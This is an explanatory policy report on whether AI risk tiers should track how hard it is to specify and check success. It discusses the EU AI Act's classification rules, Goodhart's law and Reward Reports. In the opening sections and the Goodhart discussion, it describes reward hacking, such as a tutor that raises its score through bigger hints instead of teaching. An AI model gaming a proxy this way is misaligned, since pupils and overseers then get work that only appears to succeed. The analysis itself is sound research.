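# Should AI risk tiers depend on how precisely success can be specified?

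## What it means to specify success, and why it might matter for oversight

Many AI rules sort systems into risk tiers, each with a fixed set of duties, such as keeping records, testing before sale or having a person review decisions. The European Union's AI Act assigns tiers mainly by a system's purpose. Tiers could also depend on how hard it is to say precisely what a system should achieve and to check that it has done so.

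The operators of a server room can write a temperature controller's target as two numbers, such as 18 and 27 degrees Celsius, and a thermometer shows at any moment whether the room is within that range. No instrument can show whether a tutoring program has helped fourteen-year-olds understand algebra. A pupil who gets the exercises right may have grasped the idea, copied the pattern from a worked example, or relied on hints, and the difference may show only months later, when a new topic builds on the old one.

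Each system has an objective, which is what the people responsible for it want it to achieve. Each also has a proxy, which is the measurable quantity developers use in place of the objective when they train or judge the system. The specification gap is the difference between what the proxy rewards and what the objective requires. Even the server hall has a gap, because a sensor under a cold-air vent can read 20 degrees while a rack in the far corner overheats. An engineer can find that gap in an afternoon and close it with more sensors. The tutor's gap is wider and harder to see. Suppose its developer trains it to raise the share of practice questions that pupils answer correctly. Bigger hints and easier questions both raise that share without teaching much algebra. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy in a way that fails the objective.

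The severity of a failure is a separate question, which depends on how much harm the failure would do, to how many people, and how reversibly. Existing tiers are meant to track harm. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines them as categories based on expected harm that fix in advance which safeguards apply. Ranking the two examples by severity may well reverse their order. An overheated server hall can take a hospital's records offline within minutes, while a poor algebra tutor may set a class back some weeks.

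Specification might matter to a regulator because it affects how likely a system is to go wrong and how long the problem goes unnoticed. Suppose a system goes wrong with probability *p*, then does harm at a rate of *h* per day for *T* days before anyone notices and stops it. Expected harm is roughly *p* × *h* × *T*. A regulator can infer a good deal about *h* from a system's purpose, but less about *p*, which rises when the proxy leaves room for reward hacking, and even less about *T*, which might be minutes for the server hall and a school year for the tutor. The formula fails when a single error does all its damage at once, because noticing it quickly doesn't help and severity matters most.

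A more practical reason is that a duty to test a system is only as good as its pass mark, and someone has to be able to write one. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, finds that governments have converged on matching duties to potential harm, yet no major framework has defined "acceptable risk" in measurable terms or explained how to verify that a system stays within it. An engineer could easily supply the missing number for the server hall, but any number for the tutor would itself be a proxy that doesn't fully capture success.

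### Three questions about a goal

Specification difficulty is how hard it is to state an AI system's objective, to get those concerned to agree on it, and to check whether the system met it. The check must be possible soon enough to correct the system before the harm becomes hard to undo.

A goal that is easy to name or check can still be hard to specify for a machine. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) uses a laundry-folding robot as an example of behaviour that is hard to capture in a reward, the numerical score from which such a system learns. Almost everyone agrees on what a folded shirt looks like and can check one at a glance, so the only difficulty is stating the goal in terms a machine can use. The paper's companion example is the enjoyment of a video. Anyone can name that goal, but nobody can observe it directly, so a video app is likely to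 count minutes watched instead.

People can state precisely what success means for an electricity grid and check whether it has been achieved, but they disagree about which goals the grid should serve. Physics largely determines how current flows, and operators can meter outages, load and cost as they occur. A planner could give the software that runs the grid any of several precise, measurable goals, such as the lowest average price, the fewest blackouts in a storm, or cheap power for poor households, but these goals would produce different grids. Gilbert and colleagues argue that learning software could manage a grid without reshaping it only as long as people agree on what the grid is for and whom it should serve. They point out that the same software could throttle supply as easily as distribute it more fairly.

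A goal that looks complete may cover only the conditions its writers had in mind. Success in running a power grid, for example, can be stated mainly for ordinary conditions. In 2016, extreme weather and reduced wind-farm output cut the capacity of South Australia's grid. Gilbert and colleagues recount that the system automatically tried to draw replacement power from the neighbouring state of Victoria, which overloaded the link between the two states and brought down the whole South Australian network. The rules were ambiguous about what market participants had to do in abnormal conditions.

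Other researchers draw similar distinctions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven characteristics of a task that someone might hand to an AI agent, a system that carries out chains of actions with little supervision. It lists verifiability (how much effort it takes to validate the result) separately from subjectivity (how far success is a matter of preference). It also has separate entries for criticality and reversibility, which together cover most of what this report means by severity. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei likewise separates whether everyone agrees on what a good solution is from whether a solution can be verified quickly. Wei's main claim is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. If that is right, developers who want to build a tutor will be tempted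 to train it on whatever part of teaching they can score.

### How the idea developed

In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Gilbert and colleagues argue that the main risks in most machine learning come from a model's outputs, such as unfair decisions, but that in reinforcement learning the risk starts earlier, when the task is specified. Before training begins, a designer has to decide how far ahead the system plans, what counts as reward, which information it sees and which other agents share its environment. If the planning horizon is too short, an automated car may do what its designers specified and still learn to slam on the brakes just before every stop sign. If the horizon is too long, the car, again as specified, may drive well below the speed limit to save fuel for congestion miles ahead.

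They then argue that someone has to set a bound on the kinds of behaviour and response a system may learn to influence, and that this bound is easier to draw in some fields than in others. It may rest on something natural, such as the physics of a power line, or artificial, as when people have already settled how to define and structure an activity. This is their most important point for tiers, and a legislator could turn it into a scale, with light duties where the bound is easy to draw and heavy duties where it is hard.

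Gilbert and colleagues proposed documents called Reward Reports for recording what a system optimises, which measures the developer considered and rejected, how the system could fail, who has a stake in it and what would trigger a revision. The developer also keeps a log of how the specification changes after deployment. A Reward Report describes the problem the system is meant to solve, whereas the older model card and datasheet describe a trained model and a dataset. A follow-up paper, *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), includes a blank template, with questions such as why the designers chose a system that learns over a fixed model or hand-written rules.

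A Reward Report would show a regulator how hard a goal was to specify, but that difficulty would not create any duties. The white paper recommends these reports as part of external oversight in "safety-critical domains", so outside scrutiny would still depend on what is at stake where the system is used. In that respect, the proposal is closer to the EU approach than the paper's diagnosis might suggest.

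In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) made recommendations to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was then drafting a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. They grouped their recommendations by how ready they were for use. To be included immediately, guidance had to be actionable, compatible with existing standards, and measurable or at least documentable. They considered "objectives specification" important, but listed its characterisation and measurement among additional ideas for later versions and warned that more research might be needed first.

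Barrett and colleagues come closer to a tier boundary elsewhere in the same document. They suggest that an organisation might decline to build or deploy a cutting-edge AI agent if it is capable of causing physical harm and there is a substantial chance that its objectives are mis-specified in a way nobody can adequately prevent or detect. This is voluntary and concerns only the most advanced systems, but it is more careful than a scale of vagueness alone because it also considers the severity of harm and requires both conditions to be met.

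*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes AI agents by four properties: autonomy, efficacy (how much they can change their surroundings), goal complexity and generality. Goal complexity runs from level 0, where an agent has no goal, to level 5, where it can generate its own goals and interpret underspecified ones. The paper places AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, at level 2 and a Waymo self-driving car at level 4.

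The levels grade the goals an agent can pursue, not how hard those goals are to specify. Winning at Go is extremely hard, yet the rules state the goal in full, both players accept it and counting the board settles the result. A simple goal, such as a sales target, can also be badly specified. Both the complexity of a goal and how well it is specified affect how easily people can check an agent's work. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that a person can test an agent with simple goals by comparing instructions with outputs, while an agent that plans over long periods or trades competing values against each other may pursue aims that people struggle to evaluate. They say overseeing such agents may require better technical tools and more human involvement. They offer this as a way to improve regulation by risk and by sector, not to replace either.

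### Three versions of the proposal

"Tiers should depend on specification difficulty" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

On the boldest reading, specification difficulty replaces tiers based on a system's purpose. The server-hall controller would get light duties and the tutor heavy ones, regardless of what they were for. An insulin pump would also fall into a lower tier than a program that picks background music for a café. The pump has a widely accepted numerical target for blood sugar and a sensor that checks it all day, but its failure can kill. The music program has a very vague goal but can do almost no harm. Anyone defending replacement would have to show that specification difficulty corresponds to harm closely enough in practice for such cases to be rare.

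A more modest version of the proposal would keep use-case tiers and add specification difficulty as a second criterion. If meeting either criterion is enough for the strict tier, the law covers more systems and may include the café's music. If a system has to meet both, the law covers fewer and again leaves out the insulin pump. The threshold that Barrett and colleagues suggest has this "both" form, but it applies to a decision not to deploy at all, where a narrow test is easier to justify. The second criterion is worth adding only if it identifies risky systems that purpose alone misses or clears safe ones that purpose wrongly includes, and if officials can grade it consistently.

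On the most cautious reading, purpose and severity determine the intensity of oversight (how much checking, documentation, human review and outside control a system must undergo), and specification difficulty affects only the kind. A regulator might require numerical limits and automatic alarms for the server hall. For the tutor, it might require delayed tests of what pupils remember, samples of lessons for teachers to read, and a process for deciding what the tutor should teach. Tomašev and colleagues give this reading some support when they say that tasks that are hard to verify require highly trusted agents or expensive, labour-intensive oversight. Their remark also shows that kind and intensity are hard to separate fully, since the checks that suit a vague goal tend to cost more.

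The closest existing scheme mostly fits this cautious reading. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI tasks into five tiers of oversight. It grades each stage of a task as high, medium or low on four criteria: how far someone can verify the outputs, how long and irreversible the chain of actions is, how contested the goal is, and how much accountability the decision carries. The first and third correspond to the questions about checking and agreement. The scheme does not separately grade whether anyone can state the goal. Where a machine can verify every output, as in reconciling financial settlements, checks during operation can shrink towards zero and the effort goes into reviewing the specification beforehand. Curriculum design falls in a tier for contested goals, where people keep the authority to set the goal and the AI system only advises.

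Li and colleagues offer this as guidance for designers, and turning it into law would not be straightforward. They grade each stage of a task, while a law on products usually has to classify the whole product. On their account, one coding agent can fall into several tiers at once, because a compiler can check whether its code runs, a sample of tests can only partly show whether the code does what users need, and the client may not have decided what the program is for. They also acknowledge that the grades are qualitative judgments.

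Other recent schemes rely less on how precisely success can be specified. Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, proposes a workplace management method in which the freedom a team gives an AI tool depends partly on how well defined and checkable the task is, along with the consequences of error and the tool's proven ability. Bara leaves empirical validation to future work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) would adjust human oversight of agents to the risk, reversibility, sensitivity and complexity of each action, but does not name the difficulty of specifying the goal. By contrast, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) advises regulators to stop relying on performance in standard tests and to sort systems into two tiers by field of application, because good test results may not carry over to new situations. That objection applies to the server hall as much as to the tutor,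 since a system that meets a precise target may still miss it when conditions change.

No one appears to have proposed legal tiers based on how hard it is to specify success. The nearest schemes are design frameworks, voluntary guidance and management tools, and none has been through the drafting, lobbying and enforcement that show whether a legal category works in practice. The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) quotes, allows for unstated goals by covering systems with "explicit or implicit objectives". However, whether a system counts as high-risk depends partly on its intended use.

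## How the EU AI Act assigns its tiers

Most regulators that have tried to govern AI have issued ethics guidelines and recommendations. The EU chose binding rules instead, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. A company that misclassifies a system to avoid the strict tier risks a fine.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published for comment on 19 May 2026, gives the most detailed account of the strict tier. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

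The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since amended the Act. It postpones the main duties and redefines a term that much of the classification depends on, so parts of the draft guidelines describe outdated wording.

### The steps of classification

The company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, called the provider, has to classify the system before putting it on the market.

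Some practices are illegal whatever safeguards surround them. Article 5 bars employers and schools from using AI to infer the emotions of workers or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not use live face recognition to identify people in public places, with a few exceptions. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. This ban covers tools whose makers intend them to produce such images. It also covers systems whose design and capabilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result, if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. EU law can therefore restrict a system because of what it is able to do, whatever its stated purpose, though lawmakers did this for an outright ban and not for a tier.

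A lawful AI system can be high-risk by either of two routes. Article 6(1) sets out the product-safety route, which relies on a list in Annex I of existing EU laws on products such as toys, lifts, medical devices and gas appliances. A system is high-risk by this route if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.

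The listed-use route, in Article 6(2), relies on Annex III, which names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Each area has a closed list of uses, so a system used by a school or a power company can still fall outside the tier.

Article 50 sets transparency duties for some systems, whether or not they are high-risk. For instance, chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and providers of image generators must mark the output as artificial. The Act imposes almost no duties for other systems, apart from a general one to support staff in learning about AI. A separate chapter covers the large models on which many systems run and sorts them by capability, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains.

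The European Commission writes in paragraph 70 of the draft that classification under Annex III depends only on whether the system's intended purpose includes a listed use. The intended purpose is the use that the provider states in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. Putting a person in charge of the final decision does not change that purpose, so a system that scores people's creditworthiness is high-risk whether a loan officer reviews each score or the bank acts on the scores automatically. Human oversight is a duty that comes with the high-risk tier, so a provider cannot cite it as a reason to leave the tier. It can matter only as evidence when a provider claims the exemption known as the filter.

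A provider can go through all these steps without ever saying how anyone would recognise success.

### Controllers and safety components

How strictly the Act treats a controller usually depends on whether it is a safety component, meaning a part that serves to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them.

The European Commission illustrates this with home heating. Software that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance is meant to improve efficiency, but it is a safety component if a fault could release carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. Software that learns a household's habits and adjusts the heating schedule is not a safety component, because a failure would only leave the family cold or with a higher bill. For the same reason, most smart thermostats are not safety components, unless their design or likely conditions of use make a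 failure dangerous.

Engineers can give both the combustion software and the scheduling software numerical targets and measure the results. The Commission includes only one of them because their failures would differ in severity. It also leaves out a music recommender in a connected toy, which has a much vaguer goal, because a bad choice of song endangers nobody.

The July 2026 amendments wrote much of this reasoning into the Act. The European Parliament and Council concluded that the old definition of a safety component was too unclear for providers to apply and risked making too many systems high-risk. A new Article 6(1a) excludes AI that serves solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The exclusion therefore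 depends on the harm a failure could cause, not on how precisely success can be specified. Performance optimisation can have measurable targets, but success at user assistance or convenience, which are on the same list, is hard to define.

The draft guidelines set a narrower test for critical infrastructure, which Annex III covers. The European Commission counts a system as high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity and a member state has formally identified the operator using it as critical. Pressure monitoring in a drinking-water network qualifies, as does software that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre or adjusts traffic lights to the flow of cars. Forecasts of electricity demand do not qualify, nor does software that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance while separate safety systems keep running.

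One excluded system forecasts imbalances in the electricity grid, for example over fifteen-minute intervals. The Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could mislead market players, affect grid stability and disrupt supply, but it keeps the system out of the strict tier because it sees no direct link to harm. A test based on how hard success is to specify would also put the system in a lower tier, because an operator can compare each forecast with the actual imbalance minutes later. But the same reasoning would apply to the traffic-light controller, which is in the strict tier even though a city can measure queues and waiting times at its junctions about as easily.

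The draft also gives two nearly identical grid examples. It classes software as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution or shutdowns, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check, because then it only enriches the operator's decisions. A provider might struggle to tell which description fits its product. The distinction also seems to rest partly on the operator's presence, although under paragraph 70 human involvement does not affect the class.

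The server-room controller could fall inside or outside the high-risk tier with the same target of 18 to 27 degrees. Data centre services are among the infrastructure that the guidelines cover. If the provider sells the software to cut electricity bills, and a separate system shuts down overheating racks, the draft's reasoning suggests no high-risk duties. If the provider sells it to protect the equipment from heat damage, and the operator is a critical entity, the same reasoning suggests the high-risk tier.

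Some of these exclusions may be dropped from the final guidelines. Under Article 6(1b), a system counts as a safety component if its failure would create danger, while the test in the draft's infrastructure chapter is whether the system has a direct protective function. The two tests could give different results for a system like the grid forecast.

### Exam scorers and tutors

In education, Annex III covers AI that decides admission or assigns people to schools and courses, evaluates learning outcomes, assesses what level of education someone should receive, or detects forbidden behaviour during tests.

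The European Commission reads "evaluating learning outcomes" as covering summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, but not formative evaluation, which gives feedback during learning. The wording alone could easily include any tutor that marks exercises. Under the Commission's reading, AI that scores exams or grades coursework counting towards a final mark is high-risk. Paragraph 224 excludes adaptive systems that adjust the difficulty of material, tutoring systems that give personal feedback, and analytics platforms that track progress, because the Commission considers that they generally do not make final decisions about a person's educational path.

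A test of specification difficulty would probably reverse this order. Exam boards write mark schemes, and a second examiner can re-mark a sample within days, even for essays. Nobody can check the algebra tutor's work that quickly. The Commission still has a good reason for its order, because a pupil can lose a university place over one wrong grade, while a teacher who notices poor tutoring can correct it. That reason is weaker where the teacher has no good way of noticing.

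The line between scorers and tutors is also not entirely clear. A learning assistant becomes high-risk, even if its teaching stays the same, when it writes graded reports at the end of each unit and the teacher uses them for the final mark. The Commission's category of assessing a person's level also includes AI that determines the most suitable next course or training module for a student. A tutor that only makes the next exercise harder falls outside that category, but one that moves a pupil from a basic to an advanced algebra module could fit either description.

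The tier can also depend on who chooses the system and the setting in which it is used. A language app that someone uses on their own initiative is not high-risk unless it leads to a credential that public authorities recognise. Software that watches for cheating during an exam is high-risk, but software that checks homework for plagiarism is not, because nobody monitors the pupil while they write the homework.

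### The filter

Article 6(3) is the closest the Act comes to classifying a system by its task instead of its purpose. It lets a provider take a system with a use listed in Annex III out of the high-risk tier if the system meets any one of four conditions. The exception doesn't apply to systems classified as high-risk through the product-safety route.

A system qualifies for the exemption if it performs a narrow procedural task. The European Commission gives the example of software that sorts school applications by the grade or educational level applied for, without judging the applicants. Software for visa files may scan documents, put them into fixed folders and mark exact duplicates. It loses the exemption if it labels documents as "useful" or "less useful", or scores or ranks them, because the Commission regards these as value judgements likely to affect the decision.

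A system also qualifies if it improves work that a person has already completed. For example, a tool qualifies if it checks a teacher's exam paper for grammatical errors and ambiguous wording without changing the content or difficulty. The Commission does not consider it an improvement if a tool proposes a solution substantially different from the person's own.

The remaining conditions cover software that detects patterns in past decisions and software that prepares for an assessment. A school may use AI to flag that an instructor has suddenly started grading similar work more harshly, provided a person investigates before anyone changes a grade. An official who decides on public benefits may use AI to find the relevant legal provisions, but if the AI recommends how to decide a case, it is no longer doing preparatory work.

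Even a system that meets one of these conditions stays high-risk if it profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate traits such as performance, reliability or behaviour. This rule applies only to systems with a listed use. An AI tutor is not on the list, so building a detailed profile of every pupil does not make it high-risk.

Providers decide for themselves whether the filter applies, though authorities can later overrule them. They must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments shortened the registration entry but still require providers to register.

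The Commission's rationale for the filter is that an exempt system typically does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The visa example would fit a test of specification difficulty equally well, because people can define an exact duplicate and check whether the software found one, but they have no agreed test for whether a document is "useful". Distinguishing the two accounts requires cases in which a task is precise but influences the decision, or is vague but has little influence on it.

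Assigning pupils to schools is a precise task with an influential result. The draft describes software that places pupils by home address, catchment boundaries, places available and whether a sibling already attends. A municipality can write these rules down in full and check every placement against them. The system is still high-risk, and the filter cannot exempt it, because the Commission treats the processing as profiling. The Commission treats software that matches people to apprenticeships by predefined minimum qualifications the same way. The ban on scores and ranks in document sorting also covers ranks produced by a simple formula.

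The exam-paper checker has a vague criterion for success and a marginal role. Teachers may well disagree about whether a question is ambiguous, but the tool is exempt because the teacher has already written the paper and decides what to change. Another tool drafts questions that an educator could use to assess a student's readiness for a course. It is also exempt because the educator still does the assessing, even though nobody has a precise measure of a good question.

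The Commission's exemption for an AI grade calculator, which averages a student's marks using fixed weights, points the other way. Its output is the final average for the year, so it clearly influences the result, even though the teacher makes the final evaluation. The most natural reason for the exemption is that anyone can define the correct answer in advance and check it with a pocket calculator. Precision seems to matter here, but only because it leaves the software no discretion. Taken together, the examples support the Commission's account that the filter mainly measures influence on decisions. It overlaps with specification difficulty in clerical tasks because these tend to be precisely specified and have little influence on decisions.

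### What high-risk status requires

Once a system is in the high-risk tier, the Act pays more attention to how its makers define success.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must declare that level and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system against metrics and thresholds that are set in advance and suit its purpose. The Act leaves the choice of metric largely to the provider. For example, the provider of an exam scorer could report how often its marks agree with those of human examiners. That figure is a proxy, and a scorer could do well on it while undervaluing unusual but correct answers.

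Annex IV requires the provider's technical documentation to record what the system is designed to optimise for, the main design choices and assumptions, and any trade-offs made in meeting the Act's requirements. The provider must also explain why its performance metrics are appropriate for the system. An honest explanation would describe much of the specification gap. The documentation resembles the Reward Reports that Gilbert and colleagues proposed, but it is compulsory and goes to regulators and assessment bodies. Only providers of high-risk systems have to write it. That includes the maker of the exam scorer but not the maker of the algebra tutor, even though explaining what the tutor optimises would be harder and more revealing.

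Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the risk of over-relying on it, and override or stop it. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. These factors do not include how easily the overseer can recognise a wrong output, though that largely determines what oversight can achieve. For example, a technician can overrule a cooling controller after checking a thermometer, while a teacher who doubts an essay grade has to read the essay.

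Technical standards are meant to turn such duties into something companies can check. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, is legally presumed to comply. European Parliament Research reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. The published standard covers how a company organises its work, which is easier to specify than how accurate an exam scorer has to be. The delay may have other causes too, but it suggests that much of the Act depends on definitions of success that do not exist yet.

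Standards also affect who checks a product. Under EU toy law, a manufacturer can sometimes assess its own product instead of hiring an outside body, if it has applied harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The European Commission stresses that this choice does not alter the risk class. The amended Article 43 allows self-assessment for such a product only if harmonised standards or similar common specifications also cover all the AI requirements. So a precise written requirement changes the kind of oversight without changing the tier, much as in the most cautious version of the proposal to use specification difficulty.

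None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Machinery is now covered separately, through equivalent AI requirements that the Commission must write into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

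The Official Journal, the authoritative record, dates the amending regulation 8 July 2026 and its publication 24 July. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) reports that Parliament gave its final approval in mid-June, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions. European Parliament Research gives the adoption date as 29 May, which cannot be the date of final adoption because it precedes that vote.

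### Changing the list

The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law, but only within the eight existing areas and only if the new use poses at least as great a risk as those already listed. Article 7 lists the criteria for judging that risk. They include the system's intended purpose, how widely people use it, what data it processes, how autonomously it acts and whether a person can override it. The Commission also considers the harm the system has already caused, how severe and widespread further harm could be, whether affected people can opt out or are in a weak position, and how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome. Finally, it considers the system's likely benefits and the protection that other laws already give.

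Specification difficulty is not among the criteria in Article 7. The criterion on correction and reversal comes nearest, because people can rarely correct an outcome they have not recognised as wrong. A hard-to-check system might also score badly on autonomy and override. But the Commission has to consider whether an outcome could be reversed, not whether anyone would notice that it was wrong. The criterion on past harm may even favour systems with vague goals, because it relies on evidence such as reports and documented allegations, and a failure that nobody can identify produces few of these.

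The Commission could still add adaptive tutors to the tier, since education is one of the eight areas. It would have to show that they pose a risk comparable to that of exam scorers, which would be hard because what a tutor achieves is difficult to measure.

The Commission can also change the filter, and may add a condition where concrete and reliable evidence shows that some listed systems pose no significant risk. On such evidence, it could add a condition for systems whose every output someone can promptly verify. A system would then need both a sensitive purpose and a hard-to-check task to be high-risk. School assignment software might leave the tier, but only if the Commission also dealt with the separate rule on profiling. Parents may not welcome that, since software can perfectly follow an unfair rule.

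### Fixed categories and legal certainty

The legal scholar Martin Ebers, in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), supports regulating AI by risk but argues that important parts of the Act are not based on risk. Ebers criticizes, among other things, its use of predefined, closed categories. Risk depends on how likely and how serious harm is in a particular setting, and a listed category is only a rough guide to either. A category can include harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. Ebers thinks the Act gives regulators enough tools to apply it in a way that follows risk more closely.

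The filter only partly resolves this objection. The European Commission presents it as a way of keeping classification proportionate in individual cases, but paragraph 88 rules out any separate assessment of how much risk a system poses. A listed system that is harmless for a reason outside the four conditions therefore stays in the tier. No equivalent mechanism brings a dangerous but unlisted system into the tier, so the provider or an authority would have to wait for the Commission or the legislature to change the list.

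Ebers's criticism does not necessarily support tiers based on specification difficulty, however, because a tier for "hard-to-specify systems" would also be a predefined category. It would include the café's music program but not the insulin pump.

The main argument for fixed categories is legal certainty. A provider has to know its duties before it sells a system, when nobody has yet seen how the system behaves in use. It can compare its sales brochure with the list in Annex III, and an inspector in another country who does the same should reach the same result. Grading how hard success is to specify would require judging the objective, the proxy and the available checks. The provider knows most about all three, but would have an interest in calling the task easy. Researchers can test whether trained people would agree on such grades.

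The Act still leaves some uncertainty about which tier applies. Lawmakers had to rewrite the definition of a safety component two years after the Act entered into force because providers could not tell whether it covered them. The draft guidelines on Annex III alone run to almost 150 pages and still contain the two anomaly detectors. Classifying by purpose also gives providers some room to choose their tier by how they describe a product. In the product-safety chapter, the European Commission acknowledges that providers have a high degree of control over whether a system has a safety function, and less over whether its failure would be dangerous. The failure test is harder to game because it relies on the system's architecture and failure modes, not its marketing. A specification test could likewise rely on what the system optimises and how people check it, most of which Annex IV already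 requires providers of high-risk systems to document.

### Agents with no fixed purpose

Classification by intended purpose works best when a system has a specific purpose. An AI agent that can browse, write, fill in forms and run other software gets its goals from the user, often after the sale. The user may ask it to book a train one day and to pick the best five applications for a trainee post the next, and filtering job applications is a use listed in the Act.

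If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will take its intended purpose to include them, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding such uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. This approach prevents an obvious evasion, but it means that makers of general agents must either meet the high-risk requirements for everything the agent might plausibly do or restrict its uses clearly in every document, which makes the agent less valuable to buyers.

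A company that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. A small firm that sets up an AI office assistant to screen job applicants could therefore become responsible for testing and documentation that it has no means of providing. The 2026 amendments reduce this burden by requiring the original provider to supply technical documentation, information about known failure modes, and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

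Agents often consist of several linked programs, each of which may look harmless alone. For example, one might extract data from CVs, a second compare them with a job description, and a third draft the rejection letters. The European Commission treats such a chain as a single system if the programs together serve a listed use and influence decisions about individuals. A program that would pass the filter alone does not pass it as part of such a chain. The wording is not quite consistent, because paragraph 75 applies this to agents only as long as their linked actions serve an intended high-risk purpose, while paragraph 90 could be read as denying the filter to any listed system that forms part of an agent.

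A list of purposes handles agents with open-ended goals badly, which makes specification difficulty look attractive as a basis for tiers, but a provider cannot grade the difficulty of a goal that the user has not yet set. The same agent might book a train one day and choose the best five applicants the next. The user can check the booking on the ticket but has no similar check for the choice of applicants, so the agent's grade would have to change with the task. A regulator could grade the agent by the hardest task it might receive, which would put nearly every general agent in the top tier. It could instead attach duties to individual tasks as they arise, but a law built around placing products on the market is poorly equipped to do that.

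## What theory says about optimising an imperfect measure

The case for basing tiers on how hard success is to specify rests on the claim that a system that pursues a proxy hard enough will eventually damage the objective it stands for. Economists made versions of this claim before AI researchers did, and several groups have since proved it under stated assumptions. Those assumptions largely determine which systems the claim applies to.

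### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a pattern in economic data "will tend to collapse" when policymakers try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises four mechanisms, distinguished by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, that can produce this effect. In the regressional version, the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly, as when a coach picks basketball players by height alone and gets some who are tall but not good at basketball. In the extremal version, optimisation pushes a system into unusual conditions where the old correlation no longer holds. In the causal version, raising the measure does nothing for the goal, as when bigger hints raise a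 pupil's practice score without teaching them more. In the adversarial version, other people exploit the measure for their own ends.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) model a measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error, and study what happens to G as someone selects ever higher values of M. The effect depends mainly on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. If errors follow a normal distribution, very large ones are so rare that a high score remains good evidence of a good result. If they follow a power law, huge errors are uncommon but far from negligible, so the highest scores may come mostly from those errors, and selecting for still higher scores can make G worse.

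The distribution of errors makes an enormous difference even when M and G have a correlation of 0.99. With normal errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formula implies that the measure stays informative until someone selects roughly the top one in 50 billion. With heavy-tailed errors, they suggest that selecting fewer than the top 14 per cent may backfire, and that safely selecting the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. A regulator who saw only the correlation in test data could not tell these cases apart, because test data rarely include the tail.

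El-Mhamdi and Hoang mostly assume that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption and find both mild and severe outcomes. In the benign case, the correlation between the proxy and the goal fades among the highest scores, but the goal keeps rising. For example, if errors are normal, independent and have a quarter of the goal's variance, each extra point on the proxy still adds about 0.8 points to the goal. In the strong case, the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is low, and optimising the proxy drives the goal to its minimum. Thinner tails make the goal fall faster in this case, so tail thickness alone does not determine how bad the outcome is.

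Majka and El-Mhamdi propose that researchers identify which kinds of task are prone to heavy-tailed losses. That list might be more useful to a regulator than a scale of vagueness, because rare but huge errors may make it unsafe to pursue even a precise goal through a proxy, while a vague goal can be safe to pursue this way if the errors are modest.

### Work that is only partly measured

Economists have studied the same problem in setting pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an employer who can measure only some of what a worker does. They start from a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills on the test.

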